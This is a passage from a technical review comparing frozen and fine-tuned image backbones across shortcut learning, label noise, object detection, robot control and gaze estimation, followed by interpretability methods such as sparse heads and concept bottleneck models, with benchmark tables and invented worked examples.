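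Tsoy and Konstantinov changed one block at a time in tests on the stamped photographs and found that no single block explained the full effect. In most networks, the blocks' separate contributions to encoding added up to more than 100%. The blocks interact, so removing or protecting one of them does not have a reliable effect. The researchers conclude that a remedy aimed at particular layers has to suit the dataset and the architecture.

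The table also provides an independent estimate of how much a new head can repair. The ResNet-18 had an error of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training, an increase of 16.1 points. If the head accounts for 67% of forgetting, a skewed backbone with a cleanly trained head should have an error of about 7.4%. The remaining increase of 5.3 points would come from the frozen backbone.

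Most of that third comes from the fifth block, which fits Uselis and Oh's finding that a head placed one step earlier can do better. However, the two studies are not fully comparable, because the hybrids have whole nonlinear blocks after the cut, and these may recover a core feature that a linear head cannot. Moving the head back also leaves much of the encoding in place, since the network has done about 65% of it by the end of the fourth block. An earlier layer can therefore preserve the core feature better, but it still contains the shortcut.

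### What freezing protects and what it passes on

The same measurements show that a backbone trained on clean data can protect against skewed data used to train the head. The head accounted for only 0.4% of encoding, and training it on heavily skewed data raised the error by less than a tenth of a point if the backbone had learned from clean data. The protection was weaker on CelebA, where the head of a modern convolutional network accounted for 17.5% of encoding, or 2.6 points of error. Networks with clean backbones also did worse on test images where the shortcut always worked, because they could make less use of it.

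An ordinary ImageNet backbone offers only part of this protection, since its training images had correlations of their own. Kirichenko and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs labelled "butterfly" also show flowers, and that most photographs of the tench, a fish, show someone holding it. They trained a head on frozen ImageNet features to sort photographs into nine broad classes. It scored 92% when the background was black but 86% when it came from another image. The frozen features described the background well enough for the head to use it, and a head trained on images with shuffled backgrounds relied on the background less.

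Freezing reliably protects the features from errors in the new labels. Ye and colleagues, whose theory concerned noisy core features, tested this by flipping some of the Waterbirds labels, which made the bird a less reliable guide to the label but left the background as reliable as before. They then compared three backbones, each with a new head trained on held-out images that also had flipped labels. One was a pretrained ResNet-50 that stayed frozen throughout, one was fine-tuned on the biased images, and one combined equal numbers of frozen and fine-tuned features. The scores below are accuracies on the worse of two groups, defined by background alone, so they can't be compared with the four-group figures above.

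| Flipped labels | Frozen features | Fine-tuned features | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 4% | 92.6% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| 6% | 93.0% | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 93.1% | 87.6% | 93.1% |

The frozen features performed equally well at every noise level. Fine-tuning improved them when the labels were clean but made them worse once about 6% of the labels were wrong. This is close to the theoretical threshold of 5%: the background is misleading in 5% of the training images, so the bird becomes the noisier cue when more than 5% of the labels are wrong. Combining frozen and fine-tuned features kept most of the improvement without the harm from noisy labels.

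Label noise of 6% is not unusual in practice, and people rarely know which cue is noisier in their data. This is a reason to keep at least some frozen features when the training set is small, noisy or narrow. But frozen features can also carry the backbone's faults. Retraining a head lowers the weight on a spurious feature but leaves the feature in the representation, so a second head trained on biased labels can rely on it again. When twenty tasks share one frozen backbone, each head needs to be tested separately on the groups where the shortcut fails.

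## Frozen features in object detection, control and other complete systems

In most of the experiments so far, the downstream learner was a single linear layer. An object detector or a robot's policy can have tens of millions of weights of its own, enough to extract information from frozen features that a linear head would miss. With such a learner, a frozen backbone can match or beat a fine-tuned one even when labels are plentiful. Whether it does depends on the design of the learner, the spatial detail the task needs and how closely the test images resemble the training images.

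### Detection depends on what follows the backbone

Object detectors usually start with an ImageNet backbone and fine-tune it. Vasconcelos, Birodkar and Dumoulin (2022), in *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection*, froze it instead. They trained on COCO, 118,000 photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds. The usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding many objects with few false alarms. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the true box, measured as intersection over union, exceeds a threshold. The score is averaged over classes and over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

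In their detectors, one component proposes boxes that may contain an object, and another classifies each box and adjusts its edges. Both work on the output of a feature pyramid, which combines feature maps from several stages of the backbone so that fine grids also carry information from deeper layers. The simplest version, FPN, does this in one pass from coarse to fine. NAS-FPN, whose layout comes from an automated search, combines the maps repeatedly and in both directions. A cascade adds further components that refine the boxes in turn. With a ResNet-101 backbone, the scores were:

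| Detector | Weights trained when the backbone is frozen | Trained from scratch | Fine-tuned from ImageNet | Frozen after ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPN | 21.9 million | 48.4 | 48.6 | 42.1 |
| NAS-FPN | 40.9 million | 47.2 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| NAS-FPN and cascade | 71.3 million | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.8 |

Replacing FPN with NAS-FPN raised the score by 7 points when the backbone was frozen, but by only 0.4 when it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning can adapt the backbone's features to a simple detector, but when the backbone is frozen, only the detector can adapt.

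Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to capacity, but the number of weights alone does not explain it. NAS-FPN adds 19 million trainable weights to FPN and eliminates the disadvantage of freezing. The cascade adds another 30 million but increases freezing's lead by less than a point. The way NAS-FPN mixes feature maps may therefore matter as much as its size.

Other studies also found that detectors do worse with frozen features when they have few other ways to adapt. *VL-DINO* (2026) describes adapting a detector to COCO after it had already learned to find objects. Training only its classification layers gave scores of 51.5 for the small version and 53.1 for the large one, and training every layer added 4.4 points to each. In *Multi-Modal Camera-Based Detection of Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), recall, the share of road users the detector found, was 0.316 with all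 ten backbone layers frozen and 0.440 with only the first six frozen.

The choice of detector can also make little difference. In *Beyond Classification*, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of detector on a frozen ResNet-50 to find dividing cells in tissue images. Two detectors had an F1 score of 0.72 and the third 0.75, with overlapping margins of error. F1 combines recall with the share of detections that are correct.

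### Why freezing can beat fine-tuning

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that frozen backbones score higher because long training on COCO gradually destroys useful features that an unfrozen backbone had learned from a much larger dataset.

They tested this by pretraining on JFT-300M instead of ImageNet. JFT-300M has over 300 million images, about 20% of them wrongly labelled, in 18,291 classes. After 600 passes through COCO, fine-tuned detectors gained at most 0.1 points from the larger collection. All three detectors in the table gained a full point when the pretrained features were frozen. Long fine-tuning had therefore removed nearly all the benefit of better pretraining.

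Results on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 classes, many of which have few examples, support the same explanation. Freezing a larger convolutional backbone, EfficientNet-B7, raised average precision by 2.9 points for rare classes and 1.5 for common ones, but by only 0.1 for the most frequent. When a class has few examples, the detector has little chance of relearning features that fine-tuning has damaged.

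This also helps reconcile the detection results with the classification benchmarks, where fine-tuning usually did better when labels were plentiful. COCO and LVIS have many images, but a class can still have few examples. Detectors also train a large learner on the frozen features, whereas the benchmarks trained only a linear classifier on them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues did better than plain freezing by inserting small trainable layers, called residual adapters, into the frozen ResNet-101 and training them together with the largest detector. This scored 53.0, compared with 51.8 for plain freezing and 51.1 for fine-tuning. The pretrained features could therefore be improved on, but fine-tuning the whole backbone lowered the score. All the runs used the same training settings whether or not the backbone was frozen, so a lower learning rate for the backbone alone might have narrowed the gap.

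Freezing the backbone saves less computation here than it does with a linear head, because random rescaling changes the training images, so their features cannot be computed once and reused. Freezing still avoids the backward pass through the backbone and the memory it requires.

### A much larger frozen backbone

The largest version of DINOv3, the self-supervised transformer from the benchmark comparisons, has about 7 billion parameters, over 20 times as many as the version in those benchmarks. In 2025 its developers took the same approach with this larger version, freezing it and training a 100-million-parameter detector on its features, first on the larger detection dataset Objects365 and then on COCO.

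The frozen system scored 65.6 on COCO, or 66.1 when it combined predictions from several sizes of each image. These were the best results at the time, slightly ahead of the 65.3 and 66.0 scored by a fine-tuned version of Bolya and colleagues' Perception Encoder. The lead was larger on COCO-O, which shows COCO's object categories in six unfamiliar styles or conditions. The frozen system scored 66.4 on it, and Perception Encoder scored 64.0.

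A larger lead on shifted images fits the earlier evidence that freezing protects general features. But the two systems also differ in backbone size, pretraining data and detector. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned DINOv3, so it shows that a frozen backbone can reach the top of the benchmark but not whether freezing helped.

Freezing kept the number of trained parameters low, but the finished system still has to run all 7 billion. EVA-02, a fine-tuned model with a backbone of only 300 million parameters, reached 65.4 and 65.9 on COCO. Someone who needs only a detector would lose little accuracy on that benchmark by using the smaller model, which needs far less compute to run.

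### Tasks that need spatial detail

Freezing a backbone trained on whole-image labels helps less when the task depends on fine detail. On LVIS, freezing EfficientNet-B7 raised average precision by 2.3 points for large objects but only 0.2 for small ones.

A better pretraining task can supply much of this detail without changing the architecture. DINOv3 trained ConvNeXts, a modern family of convolutional networks, to reproduce the features of its large transformer, and compared them with ConvNeXts trained on the labels of the 22,000-class ImageNet. The smallest versions had similar accuracy on ImageNet photographs, at 86.6% for the DINOv3 network and 87.3% for the label-trained one. But when a linear probe on the frozen features assigned each pixel to one of 150 categories, the DINOv3 network reached a mean intersection over union of 42.7 and the label-trained one only 24.8.

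Fine-tuning can also recover detail if the backbone divides images into small enough patches. *Now We Know?* (2026) compares two pretrained models for satellite data, TerraMind and THOR. In one comparison with patches four pixels wide, fine-tuning raised mean intersection over union from 0.642 to 0.873. With larger patches, it sometimes made results worse. The study suggests that a backbone with too few patches has little spatial information to adapt, so training mainly degrades its existing features.

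### A frozen ResNet inside a control policy

In control tasks, the downstream learner turns features into actions. In reinforcement learning, it learns to do this by trial and error from rewards. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) uses a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to supply the features. Its system, PIE-G, controls simulated bodies and robot arms from camera images alone.

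The ResNet processes each of several successive frames separately. PIE-G takes the feature maps from the second of its four stages, keeps their spatial grid and combines them across frames so that the policy can detect movement. A trainable fully connected layer then compresses them into a shorter list of numbers, s. An actor network uses s to choose an action a, and two critic networks estimate the total future reward, Q(s, a).

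Each critic learns to match a target computed from what happened next:

y = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿ min(Q₁, Q₂),

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the estimates for the situation n steps later, from slowly changing copies of the critics. Taking the smaller estimate guards against optimism. The critics reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly. All the gradients stop before they reach the ResNet.

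Freezing the visual features matters in PIE-G because the target y depends on the critics' own estimates, which are poor early in training. In an end-to-end system, errors in these estimates would also change the visual features, whereas in PIE-G they affect only the new layers.

Yuan and colleagues trained PIE-G on scenes with a fixed appearance and tested it on the same tasks with unfamiliar moving videos in the background. In the hardest version, the videos changed quickly and the ground disappeared. There, PIE-G beat the best earlier method by an average of 55% across six tasks, with gains ranging from 2% for balancing a pole to 127% for spinning an object with a finger. The 55% figure is the mean of the six percentage gains, while comparing total scores gives a gain of 45%. With easier background videos, PIE-G had the highest score on only two of the six tasks, so its advantage was mainly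 in coping with drastic changes.

The choice of stage had a large effect. Scores in the table are total rewards per attempt, out of a maximum of 1,000, and apparently come from a test with altered colours.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 840 | 884 | 845 | 306 |
| Running | 366 | 369 | 294 | 111 |
| Standing | 953 | 964 | 957 | 625 |

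Using stage 4, the usual choice for classifying images, cut the score on walking and running by about two thirds. The policy depends on where the limbs are and how they bend, which late features describe less precisely. The differences between the first two stages are mostly within the variation between runs, so the result is stronger evidence against stage 4 than for stage 2.

The researchers also fine-tuned the ResNet. On scenes with changed backgrounds, the frozen version scored higher than the fine-tuned one on walking (600 to 455), standing (852 to 771) and running (150 to 122). This matches the pattern in classification, where training on narrow data damaged features needed to classify shifted images.

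PIE-G freezes its backbone's weights, but the batch-normalisation statistics keep updating while the policy trains. During testing, the network computes these statistics from the new observations instead of using those from training. Chilamkurthy's tutorial updates the statistics by accident, but Yuan and colleagues do so on purpose and report that it improves results in the hardest scenes. If a new background raises the values across a feature map, for example, normalising with fresh statistics can remove some of the change. Some of PIE-G's robustness therefore comes from adapting to the test scenes, which a strictly frozen ResNet would not do.

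### Robots that gain from fine-tuning

Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, obtained the opposite result. They trained policies to imitate demonstrations, with 50 demonstrations for each of 50 simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button. Every backbone they fine-tuned did better than when frozen, but the size of the improvement varied so much that the ranking changed:

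| Vision transformer | Success rate, frozen | Success rate, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 65.0% | 68.3% |
| MAE (learned by filling in missing patches) | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| CLIP (learned from images with captions) | 56.2% | 76.5% |

CLIP ranked last of the three backbones when frozen but first after fine-tuning. Choosing a backbone by its frozen score and then fine-tuning it would have produced a model eight points worse than the best available. Dong and colleagues suggest that CLIP did badly when frozen because the simulator's cartoon-like pictures differ so much from the photographs it was trained on. Fine-tuning could correct this mismatch.

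The two control studies conflict less than they seem to. PIE-G's fine-tuning comparison used backgrounds that the policy had never seen, while the robot policies faced the same kind of scene in training and testing. Fine-tuning often wins when the scenes are similar and loses when they are new, as it did for classification. The learning signals also differ, because a demonstration gives the correct action directly, while a critic's target is partly an estimate. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned only transformers, at a very low learning rate, so their result does not show whether fine-tuning would have helped a ResNet. Their frozen ResNet-18 succeeded in 62.9% of attempts, well above the rate for frozen CLIP.

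They also looked for a quick way to choose a frozen backbone. Using the simulator's records, they trained linear layers to read the physical state of each scene from the features, including the position and shape of objects and the robot's joint angles. How well this worked predicted the success of the policies, with an average correlation of 0.75 across four sets of tasks, compared with −0.02 for ImageNet accuracy. Testing one ResNet this way took about four minutes, whereas training and testing a full policy took 30 hours. The main comparison included only nine backbones, so each correlation is rough, but the gap between the two predictors is large. For control, it seems to matter much more whether the features describe the layout of a scene than whether they identify its contents.

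### Unfreezing after the decoder has learned

Freezing can also be the first stage of training. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PaGE*, built a system that estimates where a person in a photograph is looking. It feeds features of the whole scene and of the person's head to a decoder, a downstream network that produces a map of likely targets. The backbone is a DINOv3 transformer, and the training set has about 200,000 images. They compared three ways of training, measuring error as the distance between the predicted and true targets in units of the image's size:

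| Training method | GazeFollow | VideoAttentionTarget | ChildPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, backbone frozen | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| Backbone and decoder together from the start | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.163 |
| Decoder first, then both together | 0.089 | 0.084 | 0.081 |

Training everything from the start roughly doubled the error. Training the decoder first and then unfreezing the backbone reduced the error by 5% to 8% compared with keeping the backbone frozen. Ye and colleagues suspect that a randomly initialised decoder passes noisy gradients to the backbone, which is also the usual reason for fitting a linear head before fine-tuning.

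The order of training may not fully explain the result. In the successful second stage, the learning rate rose slowly to a peak of one hundredth of the decoder's earlier rate. The researchers also switched off a random half of the backbone's output channels in each step, because fine-tuning was unstable and tended to overfit. Large early updates could have caused much of the damage in the end-to-end run. The experiment is strong evidence against unfreezing carelessly, but weaker evidence that a separate first stage is always necessary.

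Robotics has an older version of this approach. Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2016), in *Modular Deep Q Networks for Sim-to-real Transfer of Visuo-motor Policies*, trained one network to estimate the position of a target and the angles of a robot arm's three joints from an image. They trained another to choose movements from those five numbers, then joined the two and trained them together. Simple end-to-end fine-tuning worked poorly, so they updated the vision network with a mixture of two losses,

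L = βL_p + (1 − β)L_q,

where L_p is its error in estimating the five numbers, L_q carries the error of the control task back to it, and β sets the balance. The first term keeps the vision network accurate while the second adapts it to the movements. The final system reached to within 1.6 pixels of the target on average, compared with 17.5 for networks transferred directly from simulation.

Dong and colleagues found a similar benefit with modern backbones. Training the backbone to predict the scene's physical state while fine-tuning it for the policy raised CLIP's success rate from 76.5% to 80.1%, and the other four backbones they tested also improved. A second loss can therefore protect or add useful information that would be missing after training on the control loss alone.

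### One backbone for several systems

DINOv3 used the same frozen network for detection, segmentation and estimating depth from a single photograph. Its segmentation score of 63.0 equalled that of the best fine-tuned system, and its depth estimates beat those of earlier systems on most measures. The separate learner for segmentation had 927 million parameters, more than many entire vision systems.

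Tasks that share a frozen backbone can share a single pass through it, but only if they use images of the same size. DINOv3's detector worked on images up to 2,048 pixels across, its segmentation system on 896 and its depth system on 1,024 by 768. A robot that needed all three at those sizes would have to run the backbone three times. Using one size for all three might lower accuracy on some of the tasks.

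A shared backbone also has to work well for every task, which tends to make it large. DINOv3's backbone has about 23 times as many parameters as EVA-02's. If a small fine-tuned backbone were good enough for each task, storing one per task would take less memory than storing the large shared one for up to 20 tasks.

Fine-tuning can require separate copies of a backbone even within one system. While PaGE's backbone was frozen, the same weights processed both the whole scene and the close-up of the head. Fine-tuning improved accuracy, but Ye and colleagues trained a separate copy for each input, so the system had to store two backbones. PIE-G shares its ResNet weights between tasks, but each task needs its own batch-normalisation statistics. These amount to only 1,920 numbers up to the second stage of a ResNet-18, so they are easy to store, but two tasks with different statistics cannot share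 a forward pass.

### Why complete systems make poor experiments

Yosinski and colleagues could trace a loss of accuracy to particular layers because they changed one thing at a time. Complete systems differ in many ways at once, as a comparison of the studies that tested both methods shows:

| System | Backbone | Task data | Test scenes | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector with FPN | ResNet-101 | 118,000 images | Like the training data | Fine-tuning |
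| Detector with NAS-FPN and cascade | ResNet-101 | 118,000 images | Like the training data | Freezing |
| PIE-G | ResNet-18 | 500,000 steps of trial and error | New backgrounds | Freezing |
| Robot imitation | Vision transformers | 2,500 demonstrations | Like the training data | Fine-tuning |
| PaGE | Vision transformer | 200,000 images | Like the training data | Fine-tuning after the decoder has learned |

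No other column in the table predicts the last one on its own. The two detectors used the same images and gave opposite results, so the amount of data does not predict the outcome. Similarity between training and test scenes could explain the results of the two control studies, but not why freezing won with the larger detector. The detector comparison is the closest to a controlled experiment because only the components after the backbone changed, but the size and layout of those components changed together.

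Developers also choose settings that make their own system work. PIE-G's choice of layer, augmentation and normalisation suits a frozen ResNet, and a fine-tuned one might need different settings. PaGE's decoder was developed through many trials with a frozen backbone, so its design may also favour frozen features. A fairer test would put equal effort into tuning the frozen and fine-tuned versions.

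The most useful missing experiment for control would train the same policy on the same ResNet, once frozen and once carefully fine-tuned, and test both versions with the original backgrounds and with new ones. If fine-tuning performed better on the original backgrounds and freezing performed better on the new ones, the change of scene would explain the disagreement between the two control studies. If one method performed better on both, the cause would more likely be the type of backbone or the learning signal.

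## Whether the separation makes decisions easier to interpret

A linear head on frozen features makes the last step of a decision easy to inspect, but the features usually have no names. Researchers have tried to fix this by letting the head use only a few features per class, or by converting the features into scores for named concepts such as "curved beak". Both make the head easier to read, but work from 2025 and 2026 found that a concept score often measures something other than the concept it is named after.

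### An exact sum of unexplained features

A linear head's score for a class is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b,

where h_i is a feature, w_i its weight and b a constant. Each product w_i h_i is exactly what that feature contributed to the decision. Here is an invented example with three features, in which a score above zero means "melanoma" and b is −2.5:

| Feature | Seems to respond to | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
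|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irregular streaks | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Even colour | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| 3 | Ruler markings beside the lesion | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The score is 0.7, so the system diagnoses melanoma. Without the ruler it would be −0.5, so the ruler changed the diagnosis. An engineer could retrain the head on images where rulers don't predict the diagnosis, which might reduce the third weight to zero. The description "ruler markings" would still be correct, because retraining the head doesn't change the backbone. If the engineer fine-tuned the backbone, someone would have to check the description again.

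The table does not explain the features. If feature 1 responds to body hair as well as to streaks, its contribution is 3.0 either way, and the head does not show which of them was in the picture or how the backbone detected it. The weights can also be arbitrary. If features 1 and 3 had equal activations in every training image, weights of 0.4 and 1.5 would fit the training data as well as 1.5 and 0.4, but would make the ruler seem much more important.

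An ordinary ResNet-50 also ends in a linear layer, so each class score is an exact sum of feature contributions whether or not the features are frozen. Freezing keeps the features stable, so many heads can share them. A separate learner can still be too large to interpret, as with the detectors described above, which have tens of millions of weights.

Three claims about interpretability are easily confused, but each needs different evidence. Arithmetic is enough to show that a head is readable. Understanding its features requires tests of what they respond to. Only experiments with people can show that they predict or correct the system better.

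### Heads with few features

With 2,048 features per class, even an exact sum is too long to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, shortened it by replacing the final layer of a trained network with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero. They rescaled the frozen features to equal spread and fitted the new layer with a penalty called the elastic net:

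λ [ (1 − α)/2 × Σ w_i² + α Σ |w_i| ].

The second sum pushes unhelpful weights to exactly zero, while the first keeps the solution stable when features are correlated. Raising λ removes more features. Wong and colleagues fitted heads for a range of λ values and kept the sparsest one whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best.

With about 20 features per class, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%. The loss was larger on a dataset of ten scene types, where accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.4%. The whole ImageNet head still has about 20,000 weights to read, but a person can now inspect the 20 or so used for a single class.

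One might instead keep the original head and look only at its largest weights. Wong and colleagues tested this by restricting each ImageNet head to its ten largest weights per class, and then to all the others:

| Head | All features | Ten largest weights per class | All the other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

In the original head, the many small weights together perform nearly as well as the ten large ones, so a list of its "most important features" leaves out much of what determines its decisions.

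The researchers also ran experiments with paid online workers. In one, with 1,000 tasks, workers saw pictures illustrating five features that a head used for a class, along with the features' weights, but not the class name. They then chose which of three photographs the model would rate highest for that class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse head and 35.6% with the original, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Five features are about a quarter of those the sparse head uses for a class but a tiny fraction of those the original uses, so workers saw much more of the sparse model. That is the advantage of a sparse head, but it does not mean that each feature became clearer.

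Sparse heads also helped trace mistakes. For over 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. Workers who saw the misclassified photograph and a picture of the top feature for the wrongly predicted class said the two matched in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. So people could often see what had misled the model, but the researchers had found the feature for them and needed the correct label to do so.

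A sparse head is a new model, so findings about it may not hold for the original. They did hold in one test of a toxic-comment detector built on BERT, a transformer for text. With a sparse head, the detector appeared to treat words for religious and other groups as evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to toxic sentences changed the classification to non-toxic 74.4% of the time with the sparse head and 62.2% with the original head.

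### New features without names

A short list of features is still ambiguous if each feature responds to several things. A sparse autoencoder tackles this by replacing the features. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each feature vector h as

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the directions d_j are the same for every input and only a few of the numbers z_j differ from zero for any one of them. There are usually more directions than original features, so that each can specialise. As Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, notes, researchers commonly use these networks to look for features of language models that respond to a single concept.

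The same method can run on the output of a frozen vision backbone. It needs training only once per backbone, and any number of heads could then use the new features. But the training uses no concept labels, so each direction must be named afterwards. A person can do this by looking at the images that activate it, or a program can compare its activations with labelled images, as Network Dissection does for single units. The reconstruction is also approximate, so a head trained on the z_j may miss information that h contains. Older factorisation methods such as principal component analysis work similarly. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) lists them among the ways to find concept directions first and label them afterwards.

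### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one network, g, to predict predefined, human-named concepts from an image, and a second learner, f, to make the decision from those predictions alone, so that the output is f(g(x)). A radiologist could see that the model predicted a bone spur, correct that value if it was wrong, and get a new diagnosis.

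They compared three ways of training the two parts. In the independent version, f learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, g trains first and f then learns from its predictions, much like a downstream learner on frozen features. In the joint version, both parts train together, so errors in the final decision also change the concept predictions. In all three versions, g was a fine-tuned convolutional network rather than a frozen one.

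Koh and colleagues used two tasks. One was to identify 200 bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs, from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The other was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts. For comparison, they trained standard end-to-end networks and used linear probes to read the concepts from them. Errors for the X-ray task are root mean squared errors.

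| Model | Species error | Bird concept error | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| End-to-end network with probes | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 | 0.680 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2 to 7 points. Replacing wrong concept predictions with the true labels improved accuracy, but the test simulated an expert who is always right.

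### Building the bottleneck on a frozen backbone

The original design requires concept labels for the training images, which few datasets have. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed this requirement by freezing a trained backbone and learning the concepts from a separate set of images. For each concept they took 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and trained a linear SVM to separate their features. The vector c_i at right angles to the SVM's boundary became the concept vector. A new image with features f(x) then gets the concept score

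s_i = (f(x) · c_i) / ‖c_i‖²,

and a sparse linear head turns the scores into a decision.

The three activations in the invented melanoma example are (2.0, 0.5, 3.0). Suppose the vector for "irregular streaks" is (2, 0, 1) and the vector for "typical pigment network", a sign of a harmless lesion, is (0, 2, 0). The scores are then 7/5 = 1.4 and 1/4 = 0.25. With head weights of 1 and −2 and no constant, the total is 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the system diagnoses melanoma, apparently because of streaks. But 0.6 of the 1.4 comes from the ruler feature, so this explanation is partly wrong even though the head is perfectly readable. The SVM would pick up the ruler feature if rulers often appeared in its example images of streaks.

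Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on convolutional backbones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for COCO-Stuff and the two lesion collections. For COCO-Stuff it gives average precision, and for the lesion collections it gives the probability, also in per cent, that a random malignant lesion scores higher than a random benign one.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | Concept scores only | Concept scores plus residual |
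|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 170 | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 170 | 70.1 | 52.0 | 68.0 |
| COCO-Stuff (objects) | 170 | 77.0 | 74.1 | 76.8 |
| CUB (bird species) | 112 | 61.2 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 8 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 96.2 |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 8 | 82.1 | 73.6 | 80.1 |

With eight concepts, the score on HAM10000 was close to the original model's. The score fell by 8.5 points on ISIC, which the paper also describes as a match, by 11 on CIFAR-10 and by 18 on CIFAR-100.

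The models in the last column recover most of the lost accuracy by adding a second linear head that uses all the original features. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that this residual head changes the outcome only where the concepts led to a mistake. On CIFAR-100, though, it accounts for 16 points of accuracy, and the concept scores do not explain the final answer for the images it corrects. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes the same trade-off between keeping the original accuracy and staying faithful to the bottleneck.

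Later versions need no labelled concept images. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) creates a list of concepts automatically, trains a projection from the backbone's features to those concepts, and adds a sparse final layer. The concept labels come from a vision-language model such as CLIP, so the concepts are only as reliable as that model.

### How concept scores leak

A concept score is usually a continuous number, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts.

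Suppose the biopsy contains some hint of spread, and the model gives high-grade tumours a score of 0.80 if the cancer has not spread and 0.95 if it has. Both scores mean "high grade", so concept accuracy is perfect. But the scores also carry extra information about spread, called leakage, which the head can use to choose the treatment. A doctor who confirms the grade by changing 0.80 to 1 would unknowingly trigger the treatment for a cancer that has spread.

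Parisini and colleagues measure it by comparing the predicted score ĉ_i with the true concept c_i:

leakage about the task = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where y is the label, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. For two equally common labels, H(y) is one bit. If the true concept provides 0.3 bits about the label and the predicted score provides 0.7, the leakage is 0.4. A similar formula measures how much more the predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do.

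The measure shows differences that accuracy does not. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, two bottlenecks both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one bottleneck's head did as well as a head trained on true concepts. The other, trained with a tenth as much weight on the concepts, fell 67 points short. The two leakage scores correlated with this shortfall at 0.72 and 0.67 across models trained on CUB, and at 0.49 and 0.41 on skin lesions.

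Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity,

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

which is what the predicted concepts reveal about the label to someone who already knows all the true concepts. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, and comparing their losses. If the score for "red wing" also encodes beak shape, and beak shape is itself one of the concepts, the task leakage defined by Parisini and colleagues can rise while this quantity stays at zero. Makonnen and colleagues tested it mainly on synthetic data, where some estimates came out negative, which is impossible for real information. Both measures need true concept labels for the images of the task, and people often build a bottleneck on a frozen backbone precisely because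 they lack those labels.

### Random concepts work almost as well

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed that accuracy is weak evidence about the concepts by replacing the concept vectors with random ones. On CIFAR-100, with a frozen CLIP ResNet-50, accuracy rose towards the original classifier's as they added random vectors, and real concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random ones.

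This is because a trained head can undo the mixing. Suppose two features, a and b, are mixed into two meaningless scores, s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b. Then (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 = a, so a linear head can recover the original feature and use it as before. In general, if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are enough to recover them. This casts doubt on using accuracy to judge concept sets. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 60% by switching from 170 concepts learned from images to 527 concepts described in words, but some of that gain may come from having more scores.

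Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts themselves on computer-generated objects with a shape, a colour and a texture, such as a red striped square. They knew each object's true concepts and the correct rule for deriving its class, one of 36, from them. They trained concept vectors on labels from several sources and tried two heads with each set of vectors. One head was trained on the predicted concepts, and the other applied the correct rule.

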